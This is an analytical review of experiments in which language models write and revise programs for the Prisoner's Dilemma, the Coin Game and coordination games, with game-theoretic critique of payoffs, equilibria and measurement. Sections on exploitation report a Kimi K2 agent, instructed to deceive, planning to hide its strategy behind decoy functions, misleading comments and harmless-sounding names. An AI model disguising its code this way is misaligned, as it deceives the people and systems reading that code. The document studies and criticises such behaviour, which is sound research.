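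The labels are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the judge saw the written plans. A model told to defend its score will probably mention defence in its plan, and the judge then looks for signs of defence. Its code might be the same tit-for-tat program that another model submitted with a different explanation. Having GPT-4o label the code alone would show how much the plans influenced the labels. The researchers also don't report any comparison with human judges.

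### Less code reading during play

In both games, the programs used their rival's code most in the first meta-round, and this use then dropped sharply. The researchers plot the decline but do not list the values, so its exact size is hard to state.

The timing arises because the model has no earlier program to analyse in the first meta-round, so a program can respond to its rival's code only by reading it during play. From the second meta-round on, the model can analyse the rival's earlier program itself, and it does this better than a program can.

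The model's reply to the program with the meaningless flag is a good example. It predicts the rival's next move with a version of the rule that the model thought the rival used to choose a coin. The function has to take the rival's current code as an input, but never uses it. Taint analysis would therefore find no use of the rival's code, even though the model designed the program around that code. The prediction could also fail if the rival had since changed its rule.

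Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the models abandoned code parsing for rules based on the history of play, mostly variants of tit-for-tat. A program that had cooperated if its rival's code looked friendly now cooperated if the rival had cooperated in the previous round. This is often an improvement, because a keyword search can easily misjudge a program, while the record of the previous round shows for certain whether the rival defected. But a program that punishes only after a defection can't punish one in the last round.

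The set-up may also have discouraged the models from writing programs that read their rival's code at run time. Both prompts suggest using the `ast` module, but the second allows only `random`, `math` and `re` and forbids imports. If some programs failed when they tried to parse code, the models would have had good reason to stop trying. The researchers don't report how often programs failed.

People have had similar trouble with code analysis. The top three programs in the 2013 tournament ignored their rival's code. Glass recounts that the organisers of the next tournament built simulation into the programming language so that entrants could safely run their opponents' programs. The prompts that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner reproduce mention ways to parse the rival's code but no way to run it. The decline therefore happened with fairly crude tools, and agents might have kept using better ones.

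### Almost every program is a response

Over meta-rounds 2 to 10, GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the programs to be independent of the rival's previous program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner infer that the models kept adapting to each other after their programs had largely stopped reading the rival's code.

This figure is probably too low, because the planning prompt requires the model to begin by analysing the rival's last program, and the judge sees the resulting plan. Even a model that resubmits its last program will usually have written something about its rival first. Imitation is also hard to establish. If both instances of Kimi K2 would have written tit-for-tat anyway, their programs look alike even though neither copied the other.

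A simple control would be to show the judge a program together with a rival's program from a different run, so that any link it found would be a coincidence. The 9.9% would be evidence of adaptation if the judge called 30% of these mismatched programs independent, but only weak evidence if it called 12% independent.

The more direct approach is to withhold the rival's code from some of the models. In one experiment in *RevengeBench* (2026), a language model revises a program over five rounds of 30 simulated games each. At the start, the model receives either the rules alone, the rules and a reconstruction of its opponent's code, or the rules and the actual code. It sees the game results in every condition, so the comparison isolates what the code adds. However, the opponent's program never changes, so the experiment can't show how two models adapt to each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's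 models do adapt to each other, but they always receive the rival's previous code, so there is no baseline without it.

### Simpler programs in one game, more complex ones in the other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both measures of complexity fell from one meta-round to the next. In the Coin Game, both rose until the final meta-round, when they dipped slightly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner attribute the difference to the games, because tit-for-tat is a short program that does well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and is hard to exploit, while the Coin Game requires spatial reasoning.

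This explanation is plausible. The Coin Game also makes it less likely that the programs became simpler because the models had more to read. The record in the prompt grows with every meta-round in that game too, but the programs there became more complex.

Cyclomatic complexity may have fallen in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because the programs read their rivals' code less. Removing the check for suspicious text from the example program above lowers its complexity from 4 to 2, but the program still plays the same way against any rival whose code doesn't contain that text. Measuring the programs without the lines that handle the rival's code would show whether the rest of the strategy also became simpler.

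Lower complexity doesn't imply more cooperation, since CooperateBot and DefectBot both have a cyclomatic complexity of 1, the lowest possible. The researchers report average payoffs for each pairing, but not how payoffs or cooperation changed over the meta-rounds. The main evidence that the simpler programs were cooperative is the researchers' statement that the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, but they don't say how many programs this covers.

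It is unclear whether the more complex programs in the Coin Game were also better. A model that patches its program after every match will produce longer code whether or not the patches help. Playing the programs from the tenth meta-round against the rivals from the first could test this. The dip at the end, which the researchers call an end effect, may be chance, because the Coin Game prompt doesn't give the total number of meta-rounds.

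### Is mutual tit-for-tat an equilibrium?

Suppose both models in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up with plain tit-for-tat, so their programs earn 30 points each. This is not a program equilibrium, because a program that defects only in the last round earns 32. Defecting earlier as well does not earn more.

Consider a program that plays tit-for-tat at first but always defects in the last k rounds. It earns 3 points in each of the first 10 − k rounds, 5 for its first defection, and 1 in each of the remaining k − 1 rounds, when tit-for-tat defects as well:

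3(10 − k) + 5 + (k − 1) = 34 − 2k.

This gives 32 points for k = 1, 30 for k = 2, the same as full cooperation, and 28 for k = 3. An isolated defection earlier in the match lowers the score, because the player earns 5 and then 0 when tit-for-tat retaliates, instead of 3 and 3. The best possible score against tit-for-tat is therefore 32.

If both players switch to defecting in the last round, each can gain by defecting one round earlier. The table shows what the program on the left earns against the program at the top. Every program plays tit-for-tat until its planned defections begin.

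| | Never defects first | Defects in last round | Defects in last 2 | Defects in last 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defects first | 30 | 27 | 25 | 23 |
| Defects in last round | 32 | 28 | 25 | 23 |
| Defects in last 2 | 30 | 30 | 26 | 23 |
| Defects in last 3 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 24 |

In each column, the best reply starts defecting one round before the rival does. If the players keep revising this way, the pattern continues beyond the table until both defect in every round and earn 10 points each. When two programs ignore each other's code and are certain to cooperate in some round, they can't be an equilibrium, because a player could gain by defecting in the last such round. Duclaux and colleagues point out more generally that a program that learns nothing about its rival's program amounts to a plain choice in the base game, which here is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end.

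Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe approximate program equilibria, which allow small gains from deviating, but they don't say how small. For two tit-for-tat programs, the largest gain is 2 points, or about 7% of the 30 each earns. But the largest gain is also 2 points if both programs defect in the last round, in the last five, or in every round except the first, where each earns only 12 in total. A tolerance of 2 points would therefore also count almost complete defection as an approximate equilibrium, so we can infer little from the term about how much the programs cooperate.

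Repeated revision could lead the models to defect earlier and earlier. If both start with tit-for-tat and each always writes the best reply to its rival's previous program, their programs start defecting one round earlier in each successive meta-round. By the tenth meta-round, the programs cooperate only in their first round. Each side earns 210 points over the whole run, compared with 300 if both had kept tit-for-tat.

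A model that plans further ahead has a reason not to defect in the last round. Defecting there gains 2 points once, but if the rival responds by doing the same from then on, both earn 28 points instead of 30 in every later meta-round. The defection breaks even if only one more meta-round remains and loses points if two or more remain. This reason therefore disappears towards the end of the run, and the prompt for the Prisoner's Dilemma includes the total number of meta-rounds. One could check whether the models took advantage of this by comparing last-round defections in the ninth and tenth meta-rounds. The researchers' description doesn't show whether they did, because tit-for-tat with a defection in the last round could still pass as a variant of tit-for-tat.

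The result depends heavily on the fixed number of rounds. Two tit-for-tat programs would be in exact equilibrium if a match instead continued after each round with a probability of at least two thirds and the players wanted to maximise their expected total. A player could then never be sure that a defection would go unpunished.

### Protecting the last round by reading code

When programs can read each other's code at run time, they can remove the gain from defecting in the last round, even when everyone knows the number of rounds. For example, a program can play tit-for-tat for nine rounds, then keep playing it in the tenth only if its rival's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defect.

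```
def strategy_function(my_history, opp_history,
                      my_program_code, opponent_program_code):
    if (len(my_history) == 9
            and opponent_program_code != my_program_code):
        return "D"
    return opp_history[-1] if opp_history else "C"
```

Two copies of the program cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining copy plays tit-for-tat but defects in the last round. The best reply to that strategy is to cooperate until the last two rounds and then defect, which also earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the pair is an exact program equilibrium with full cooperation.

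The check can also cover more than one round. If it covers all ten, the program is effectively CliqueBot. The table compares these versions, again in points for a ten-round match.

| Rounds that depend on the code check | Two exact copies | Best a deviating player can earn | Two versions with different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (tit-for-tat) | 30 | 32 | 30 |
| Last round | 30 | 30 | 28 |
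| Last 2 rounds | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| All 10 (CliqueBot) | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Checking only the last round is enough to make deviation unprofitable, and it loses far fewer points than CliqueBot does when the other program differs only in its variable names. With this check, a program that deviates can at best earn the same as one that cooperates. Checking the last two rounds makes even the best deviation lose 2 points. The program still harms outsiders such as plain tit-for-tat, against which it defects in the last round and earns 32 points to its rival's 27.

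Two models would first have to write exactly the same text, and revision can help because each sees the other's previous program. But if both copy each other at the same time, they swap programs and still don't match. One has to keep its program while the other copies it. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's set-up, the copying model would also have to reproduce the whole program in its plan, since the second prompt doesn't include the rival's code.

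A check that looks for signs of defection instead of identical text avoids this problem but can fail in other ways. The program with the variable `suspicious` searches its rival's code for `len(my_history) == 9`. It contains that text itself, so two copies flag each other, defect in the last round and earn 28 points each. A rival could avoid detection by writing `len(my_history) > 8` instead.

Running the rival's program would be more reliable. In the tenth round, a program could run its rival on a history of nine rounds of cooperation and defect if the result is "D". This would work however the rival's program was worded, but if both programs did it, they would need a way to avoid endlessly running each other, as εGroundedFairBot has.

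With the tools they had, the models may have had little to gain from reading their rival's code at run time. A tit-for-tat player loses 3 points out of 30 if its rival defects in the last round, and a faulty check of the code can lose nearly as many. The other nine rounds provide reliable information about the rival without any code analysis. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no past moves, so a program can condition its move on its rival only by reading the rival's code. One-round matches would therefore be a better test of whether models give up run-time reading when it matters.

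## Programs written to exploit or mislead a rival

The deceptive instruction allowed Kimi K2 to mislead its rival, and the score-maximising instruction did not prohibit exploiting a cooperative partner. Neither approach scored very well.

### Payoffs by pairing

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner plot the average payoffs for each pairing but don't list the values. In both base games, agents of all three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents. Cooperative agents earned moderately less against deceptive and score-maximising agents. Deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. Score-maximising agents were the strongest in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the ranking depended on the pairing.

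High scores against cooperative agents are weak evidence of exploitation, because cooperative agents also did best against each other. Anyone benefits from a partner who cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instead infer exploitation from the lower payoffs of cooperative agents against the other types. But a cooperative program can lose points without its rival gaining any, as these ten-round matches show:

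| Cooperative program | Rival | Cooperative program's points | Rival's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates throughout | 30 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects in the last round | 27 | 32 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternates, starting with defection | 25 | 25 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects throughout | 9 | 14 |
| CooperateBot | Defects in the last two rounds | 24 | 34 |

The cooperative program loses about as much in the third match as in the last, but the rival earns more than the 30 points from mutual cooperation only in the last. Both programs do badly in the fourth match. Establishing exploitation therefore requires the rival's score as well. Dividing the gap between the two scores by five also shows how many more times one player defected against a cooperating opponent than the other did.

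Average scores don't show how the exploitation was distributed across matches. If a rival defects against tit-for-tat in the last round of every match, the averages are 27 and 32. They are the same if nine matches out of ten are fully cooperative and in the tenth a program defects throughout against CooperateBot. The victim's losses would be small and regular in the first case but rare and large in the second, where it might prevent them by revising its program.

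In the Coin Game, a lead may reflect only better navigation. If one player collects eight coins of its own colour and the other collects two, the score is 8 to 2 and neither has taken the other's coins. The score is also 8 to 2 if each collects six of its own and the first also takes two of the other's, because each coin taken gives the taker one point and deducts two from the other player. Score-maximising agents may therefore have led because they were told to be efficient, because they took more of their rivals' coins, or both. Counting the coins each agent collected by colour would distinguish these explanations.

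Each pair also stayed together for ten meta-rounds, so an agent that exploited its partner had to face the partner's next program. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* compares four ways of sustaining cooperation between language models, none of which is visible code. It finds that cooperation based on repetition deteriorates drastically when the co-players vary. Cooperative agents might therefore lose more if they met a new rival in every meta-round.

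### Which reader a disguise could fool

An agent could disguise its program's code to mislead the rival's program, which reads the code during the match, or the rival's model, which reads it afterwards.

The program is much easier to fool. If it searches for certain words, its rival can include or avoid them without playing differently. But most programs had largely stopped reading their rival's code after the first meta-round, so this trick had few chances to work. Disguised code has no effect on tit-for-tat, which responds only to moves.

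Duclaux and colleagues describe what happens when players can completely hide a change of program. A player has "undetectable deviations" if they can always replace their program with one that makes any move they like and that the rival can't distinguish from the original. If both players can do this, the pure-strategy equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as those of the base game, which in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

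Access to the rival's exact code rules this out, because each group of indistinguishable programs then contains only one program. For the dilemma, every group would have to contain both a program that cooperates and one that defects. However, the theorem concerns the information a program receives, and a crude program may not use all of it. A keyword search, for example, gives the same result for any two texts with the same keywords, so in practice it can't distinguish them.

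DupocBot doesn't have this weakness, because misleading names or comments can't make a false statement provable, but it needs its rival's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also define a version that receives only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. This version adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. The actual rival may not be one of those programs, so a defector can exploit this version.

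The rival's model is harder to deceive because it reads code better and also has the result of the match. Kimi K2's scores on the obfuscated SPARC programs suggest that arbitrary names alone would not hide much from it. Names chosen to mislead could do more damage, but SPARC didn't test them.

Deceiving the rival's model also can't help in the current match, because the model reads the disguised program only after that match is over. The disguise can influence only the model's next program. To benefit, the deceiver has to guess what the misled model will write, then submit a program that exploits it. This is impossible in the tenth meta-round, because the rival's model writes no further program.

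A simpler trick is to submit a cooperative program and then replace it with an undisguised defector, since the rival's model has read only the old version. The switch scores well if the rival has responded with CooperateBot, but not if it has responded with tit-for-tat.

### A look-ahead program for the Coin Game

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner publish one deceptive agent's full plan and program from the ninth meta-round of the fifth run. The agent was player B, with the blue coin. Its rival, player A, was a score-maximising agent with the red coin.

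In its plan, the model first summarised A's previous program. According to this summary, A went for the red coin unless the blue one was at least two steps closer. It used no random numbers and took no account of past moves. The model concluded that B could predict A's next square and choose the best reply. It asked for a program that would:

1. list B's possible moves;
2. work out A's next move for each of them;
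3. calculate B's points minus A's points after both moves;
4. choose the move with the highest result, using three further rules to break ties.

The plan also asked the developer to hide the look-ahead behind a decoy function, misleading comments and harmless-sounding names.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the result a "one-ply minimax algorithm", meaning it looks one move ahead and chooses the best option given the opponent's reply. This describes the plan well, but the printed program works differently.

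The first problem is that the program swaps the coins when it simulates A. The function that predicts A's target takes A's own coin first and the other player's second, but the program passes in B's coin first, so the simulated A treats B's blue coin as its own. This reading relies on the variable names, because the paper doesn't print the helper function that locates the coins. If that function returned the coins in the opposite order, the prediction would be correct, but the program would score the coins incorrectly.

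The scoring also has a smaller error. When B takes the red coin, B gains 1 point and A loses 2, a difference of 3, but the program counts it as 2. The same error occurs when A takes the blue coin.

Neither error affects the choice of move much, because the prediction has no effect on that choice. The function that predicts A's target receives B's new position but never uses it, so the simulated A makes the same move whatever B does, and the program subtracts the same number from every option.

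For example, suppose B is in the top left corner of the 3 × 3 board for which the program calculates distances. The blue coin is one square to the right of B, the red coin is one square below B, and A is in the middle of the bottom row. Because the edges wrap around, A is one step from the blue coin and two from the red. Under the rule in the plan, A heads for the red coin and collects nothing on this move, but the simulated A takes the blue coin.

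| B's move | Score in the printed program | Score with A's coin corrected | Actual difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the red coin | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Take the blue coin | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take neither | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 | 0 |

B takes the red coin in every version. In effect, the program takes the red coin if it is one step away, otherwise takes the blue coin if that is one step away, and otherwise makes the first move on the list. Even a correct prediction would have added little, since the players move simultaneously and A can't respond to B's move in the same step. The planned tie-breakers might have used the prediction, but the program doesn't include them.

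The short rule may still have worked reasonably well. No square on this board is more than two steps from any other, and repeating the same move brings B next to any stationary coin within two moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report the match's score.

Most of the planned disguise is missing too. The program has no decoy function and no comments, and the loop that tries out B's moves is in plain view. It keeps only a neutral function name and some helper functions with the same names as A's. The programming prompt may be partly responsible, because its instructions were to write only the function and leave out comments. A reader would see that the program simulates an opponent but might not notice that the simulation has no effect.

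In their discussion of risks, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner write that the deceptive agents have both the intent and the capability for exploitation. The plan certainly contains an intention to deceive, which the instruction had invited, but the program is poor evidence that the agent could carry out anything as elaborate as the plan.

### What the "feint" label measures

GPT-4o labelled programs from the second meta-round on, 360 per instruction type in each base game. Deceptive agents made the most exploitation attempts and were the only ones to use feints with any significant frequency. Cooperative agents rarely did either. The paper plots these rates, as it does the payoffs, but does not list the values.

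Some of the difference in feints comes from the procedure, because only the deceptive instruction asked the model to describe any deception in the plan that GPT-4o later read. GPT-4o could therefore have labelled the Coin Game program a feint because of its plan, although the code contained little of the disguise.

GPT-4o also had no information about what happened next, so it couldn't assess whether the rival misunderstood the code. The feint rate measures how often a model appeared to be trying to mislead its rival, not how often the rival was misled or whether the deceiver gained anything from it.

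The experiment produced some of the missing evidence, because each model analyzed its rival's last program and researchers can compare that analysis with what the program does. In the Coin Game example, A's analysis in the tenth meta-round would show whether A had misunderstood B's program.

A rival might misread a disguised program for another reason, such as complicated code. To test whether the disguise is the cause, an experimenter could write an undisguised version that makes the same moves, then show each version to separate copies of the rival's model. If the disguise works, the copies that see the disguised version will describe the program less accurately and write worse programs in response. The deceiver benefits only if its next program also earns more against those programs than against the ones written in response to the undisguised version.

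### A flaw in the code or a cooperative rival

A program may exploit a flaw in its rival's code, or simply the fact that its rival cooperates. For example, a rival might cooperate with any program whose code contains a certain word. A model that reads the rival's code can write a program that includes the word and defects in every round, but the word will be useless against most other programs. Defecting in the last round against tit-for-tat doesn't require finding such a flaw, and it works against any program that responds only to past moves and would have cooperated in that round.

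B's short rule in the Coin Game, to take the red coin whenever possible, would harm any player that mostly collected its own colour, even though the model's detailed analysis of A's code makes the program look like an attack on a flaw. According to the model's plan, A went for the blue coin only when it was two steps closer than the red coin. On a 3 × 3 board, this can happen only if A is already standing on the blue coin. A therefore almost always headed for its own red coin, much as a cooperative player would, and took the blue coin only if it happened to be on the way.

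The published results don't separate these two kinds of exploitation. The payoffs combine them, and GPT-4o's label for exploitation attempts covers any perceived weakness, which could include a willingness to cooperate. Withholding only the rival's code from the exploiting model would help separate them, because any remaining gains would not depend on reading that code.

Comparing deceptive agents with score-maximising ones doesn't isolate the value of deception either. Only the score-maximising instruction includes directions to be efficient and to defend the score, so the two instructions differ in more than the permission to mislead. A cleaner experiment would add only that permission to the score-maximising instruction.

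## Searching for the best reply to a rival's source code

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the models revised their programs freely and submitted them without a trial run. Other researchers turn revision into an explicit search for a best response, the program that earns most against a given rival:

1. Freeze the rival's program.
2. Have the language model write a program in reply.
3. Play the two programs against each other.
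4. Give the model the score and any error messages, and have it improve its program.
5. After a set number of attempts, freeze the new program and search for the rival's reply to it.

The search returns the best program the model happened to write, which may fall well short of the best possible one.

A program whose code is frozen can still play different moves against different rivals if it reads their code. For instance, CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so the best reply to a frozen CliqueBot is a copy. If the frozen program can't read its rival's code, the best reply in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is always to defect.

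### How repeated best replies can end

Suppose players A and B take turns in the one-shot dilemma and choose among CooperateBot, DefectBot, CliqueBot and DupocBot. Each switches only if another program earns more than the current one. If A starts with CooperateBot and B with DupocBot, the replies can go round in a circle:

| Switch | A's program | B's program | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | CooperateBot | DupocBot | 3, 3 |
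| 1 (B) | CooperateBot | DefectBot | 0, 5 |
| 2 (A) | DupocBot | DefectBot | 1, 1 |
| 3 (B) | DupocBot | CooperateBot | 3, 3 |
| 4 (A) | DefectBot | CooperateBot | 5, 0 |
| 5 (B) | DefectBot | DupocBot | 1, 1 |
| 6 (A) | CooperateBot | DupocBot | 3, 3 |

Each switch is a best response, but after six switches both players have returned to their original programs. Each player averages about 2.2 points over the cycle, less than the 3 points each earned at the start.

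The outcome depends on how the players break ties. At switch 2, A could also have answered with DefectBot, which earns the same 1 point, and neither player could then have gained by switching again. At switch 3, B could have answered DupocBot with another DupocBot, which earns the same 3 points as CooperateBot. The players would then cooperate, and that pair of programs is also stable.

The score of a single match can't break these ties, so the choice will depend on the language model's habits. A model that favours short programs would answer DefectBot with DefectBot, and both players would be stuck defecting. Playing each candidate against a copy of itself would also help, since two DupocBots earn 3 points each and two DefectBots earn only 1 each.

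### Best replies in games without a dilemma

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses OpenAI's o4-mini for this kind of search and calls the method Programmatic Iterated Best Response. The paper starts from a problem in reinforcement learning, where a player's strategy is usually stored in the weights of a neural network. Giving one network's weights to another as input is impractical because there may be millions of them, and because reordering the hidden units changes the list of weights without changing the network's behaviour. A network large enough to process its rival's weights would also have more weights of its own, so the rival would have to be larger to process those.

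Source code avoids both problems, and a language model can approximately interpret it. No general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do, so the model predicts the rival's behaviour and may be wrong, whereas DupocBot searches for a proof. Test games then reveal some of the model's mistakes.

The two players take turns. On each turn, the model receives the other player's current code and writes a program in reply. The program first runs in an isolated environment, and if it crashes, the model gets the error report. It then plays several games against the rival's program, which is held fixed, and the model gets the full record of positions, moves and rewards. A tool called TextGrad uses this feedback to change the prompt, leaving the model's weights fixed, and the model writes the program again.

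The finished programs do not receive each other's code, so code is read only between rounds. Without run-time reading, a stable pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the base game, although the paper concludes that its method seeks program equilibria. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, exact best replies would reach mutual defection after one turn each.

The experiments could not reveal this, because none of the games contains a temptation to defect. Three are coordination games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The hardest is the Climbing Game:

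| | Rival plays 0 | Rival plays 1 | Rival plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You play 0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| You play 1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| You play 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Whatever raises one player's payoff raises the other's by the same amount. The hard part is agreeing on the best combination, and repeated best replies can miss it. If you start by playing 2, your rival's best reply is 1, for a payoff of 6. Your best reply to that is also 1, and you both get 7. Neither of you can then reach 11 alone, because if one switches to 0 while the other stays at 1, you both get −30.

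In the experiments, o4-mini's programs avoided this problem. The players' combined payoff settled at the maximum of 22 almost immediately in one game, and at the maximum of 6 in the simplest coordination game. In the third game, where some combinations of actions carry a penalty, the programs reached the best outcome after one update.

The published programs for the Climbing Game always play 0, and their comments include messages to the rival, whose model reads them along with the code. One comment says the program is matching the rival's cooperation and adds "Please keep playing 0." When both players want the same thing, an agent has no reason to write a false message, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma an agent that plans to defect could write the same one. The paper justifies sharing code only for fully cooperative settings, where nobody gains by deceiving, and for zero-sum games in self-play.

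The fourth task, Level-Based Foraging, takes place on a 5 × 5 grid with two players and up to two items of food. In the original game, players can compete for items that one of them can collect alone. The paper uses a version in which both must load every item together, so neither gains by keeping the other away from an item. The results were much less steady. Some test games came close to 0.554, which the paper gives as the best achievable combined reward, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later steps. At some steps the code failed to run. Both published programs choose their target at random before each move, so the players may head for different items, which could explain part of the fluctuation.

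At the end, the algorithm returns the pair that earned the highest combined payoff during the search. This rule is sensible for a coordination game, because no player can gain by deviating alone from the outcome with the highest combined payoff. In a dilemma, however, it can select a pair in which one player exploits the other. Suppose the search starts from two CooperateBots. A's best reply is DefectBot, for a combined payoff of 5, and B's reply to that is DefectBot, for a combined payoff of 2. The algorithm records pairs only after an update, so it would ignore the starting pair and return the pair worth 5, in which A exploits B.

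### A growing pool of opponents

Best replies also go round in circles in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) prevent this by keeping every earlier strategy in a pool. A "policy" here is a strategy, and the "oracle" is whatever procedure finds the best response. Each iteration computes an equilibrium in which players may use only strategies from the pool, possibly at random, and then adds a best response to that mixture:

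| Pool | Equilibrium over the pool | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | Nothing earns more than a draw |

The equilibrium step always has a solution because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, any finite set of programs has an equilibrium if players may choose among them at random.

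A pool of programs stops the circling but does not prevent lock-in. If the pool contains only CooperateBot and DefectBot, the equilibrium in the one-shot dilemma is DefectBot, and DupocBot could enter only if a tie were broken in its favor. Adding DupocBot would create a cooperative equilibrium, and the software would then have to choose between that and mutual defection.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the PSRO loop but finds each response by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write a Python program instead of training a neural network. The model receives either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a summary in plain English. The prompt can cover all of these opponents, only those above a minimum weight, or the five with the highest weights. The programs see only past moves and other details of the game, so here too the model reads code only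 between rounds.

The researchers compare three ways of writing the response:

- a single attempt;
- refinement, in which the model rewrites a losing program up to ten times;
- AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model mutate many programs in parallel and favours those with high scores.

Refinement stops as soon as the program no longer loses to the equilibrium mixture, which is a weak requirement. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every program with positive weight in that mixture breaks even against it, so the model could pass by resubmitting one of its opponents.

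The two test games are 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors and 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a form of poker played with a six-card deck. Both are zero-sum, so the players have nothing to cooperate on, and the results show only how well the programs win and avoid losing.

In rock-paper-scissors, Hennes and colleagues ran the loop for 20 iterations, then tested the final mixture against 43 programs that people had written for competitions. The table shows the average throws won minus throws lost per match, and the result against the most difficult opponent.

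| Method | Average margin | Largest loss to one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, with summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Refinement, with the code of five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Single attempt, with summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Single attempt, with no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| Neural networks in place of code | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 |

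Information about opponents mainly prevented large losses. Without it, the single-attempt programs won by about the same average margin, but their worst loss was nine times as large. Gemma 3, a language model that predicts each throw directly, had the highest average, but it needs 1,000 model calls per match, while a finished program needs none.

The results do not show clearly whether source code is more useful than a summary. One measure is the average margin minus the largest loss. With refinement and five opponents in the prompt, code scored 122.1 on this measure and summaries scored −44.3. When the prompt included only opponents above a minimum weight, summaries scored higher, at −26.4 compared with −125.8 for code. Each figure is an average of five runs, which varied widely. The 122.1 is also the highest score among 14 variants tested on the same 43 opponents, so it probably overstates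 how well that variant would do against new ones.

The strongest single program, with an average margin of 238.3, combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next throw and gives far more weight to those that have recently been right. One method assumes that the opponent is predicting the program's throws in a similar way, and works out the reply to that prediction. Much of the program's code is therefore used to infer from moves what a program that reads its opponent's source at run time could look for there directly.

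In poker, AlphaEvolve's programs beat an opponent that never raises and folds only when it must by 110.3 points, while an equilibrium strategy computed for a single hand beat it by 62.1. The programs lost to that equilibrium strategy by only 4.4 points. Hennes and colleagues take the small loss as a sign of robustness, but it is a weak test, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit its opponents' mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy of throwing at random, but loses every throw to a program that always plays paper.

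Response oracles also suit problems that are not games in the usual sense. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), one side writes programs that solve problems and the other writes programs that generate the problems. The paper calls each new program an "approximate best response", which also accurately describes Gemini's programs.

### One program for every player

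In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) uses two games that contain a dilemma but removes the separate players. A language model writes one program for all ten agents and revises it three times. Gallego prompts the model to maximise the average reward per agent and tells it that all agents will run exactly the same code.

A best-response search looks for the program p with the highest payoff U(p, q) against a rival's fixed program q. If both players use the same program, the search instead maximises U(p, p), so any change to p changes both players. Sharing a program therefore removes the incentive to defect on a rival. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a shared program that cooperates earns each player 3 points, and one that defects earns each 1. A player gets the temptation payoff of 5 only by defecting while the other cooperates.

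Copies of one program can behave differently because each receives its own agent number. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which also has all agents run one program, describes programs that divide up territory or rotate duties. A shared program for the dilemma could have agent 1 defect and agent 2 cooperate, but they would average 2.5 points, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. No shared program therefore does better than CooperateBot, although a player who can submit different code can easily exploit it.

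In Gallego's first game, Gathering, agents collect apples and can shoot each other with a beam that removes a player for 25 steps. In the second, Cleanup, apples grow only if the nearby river is clean enough. An agent loses 1 point for removing waste, but everyone benefits from the cleaner river.

Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. Both showed the model the previous program and its average reward. The richer kind added four measures with short definitions: efficiency, equality of rewards (1 if all agents earn the same, and sometimes below zero when some lose points), sustainability (how late in the game agents still find apples) and peace (how few agents the beam has removed). The table shows averages over three runs, each with five test games.

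| Game and model | Efficiency, reward only | Efficiency, richer feedback | Equality, reward only | Equality, richer feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 0.09 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Richer feedback made a clear difference to efficiency only in Cleanup, where it raised Gemini's score by 54%. The evidence for this is limited because individual results overlapped, ranging from 1.44 to 3.49 with richer feedback and from 1.16 to 2.57 without it.

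The efficiency measure can't have helped. It is the total reward of all agents per time step, so with ten agents and 1,000 steps it equals the average reward, which the model already had, divided by 100. Any new information must have come from the other three measures.

Gallego explains that opposite mistakes can produce the same reward. Suppose a team does best with four cleaners and earns the same lower reward with two as with seven. The reward alone doesn't show whether to add or remove cleaners. Sustainability falls when there are too few, because pollution stops the apples from growing, and equality falls when there are too many, because the cleaners give up reward while others collect the apples. In Gathering, the reward alone shows which change to make, and the two kinds of feedback lead to similar results.

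The published programs fit this account. With richer feedback, the number of cleaners in Cleanup rises with the amount of waste, and agents move to positions where they can remove more of it. With reward alone, only four of the ten agents ever clean, each only when pollution exceeds a fixed level. In Gathering, a program from the reward-only condition has elaborate rules for shooting other agents, even though they all run the same program. The program from the richer condition assigns each apple to the nearest agent and never shoots. Gallego chose these examples from representative runs, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how common it was.

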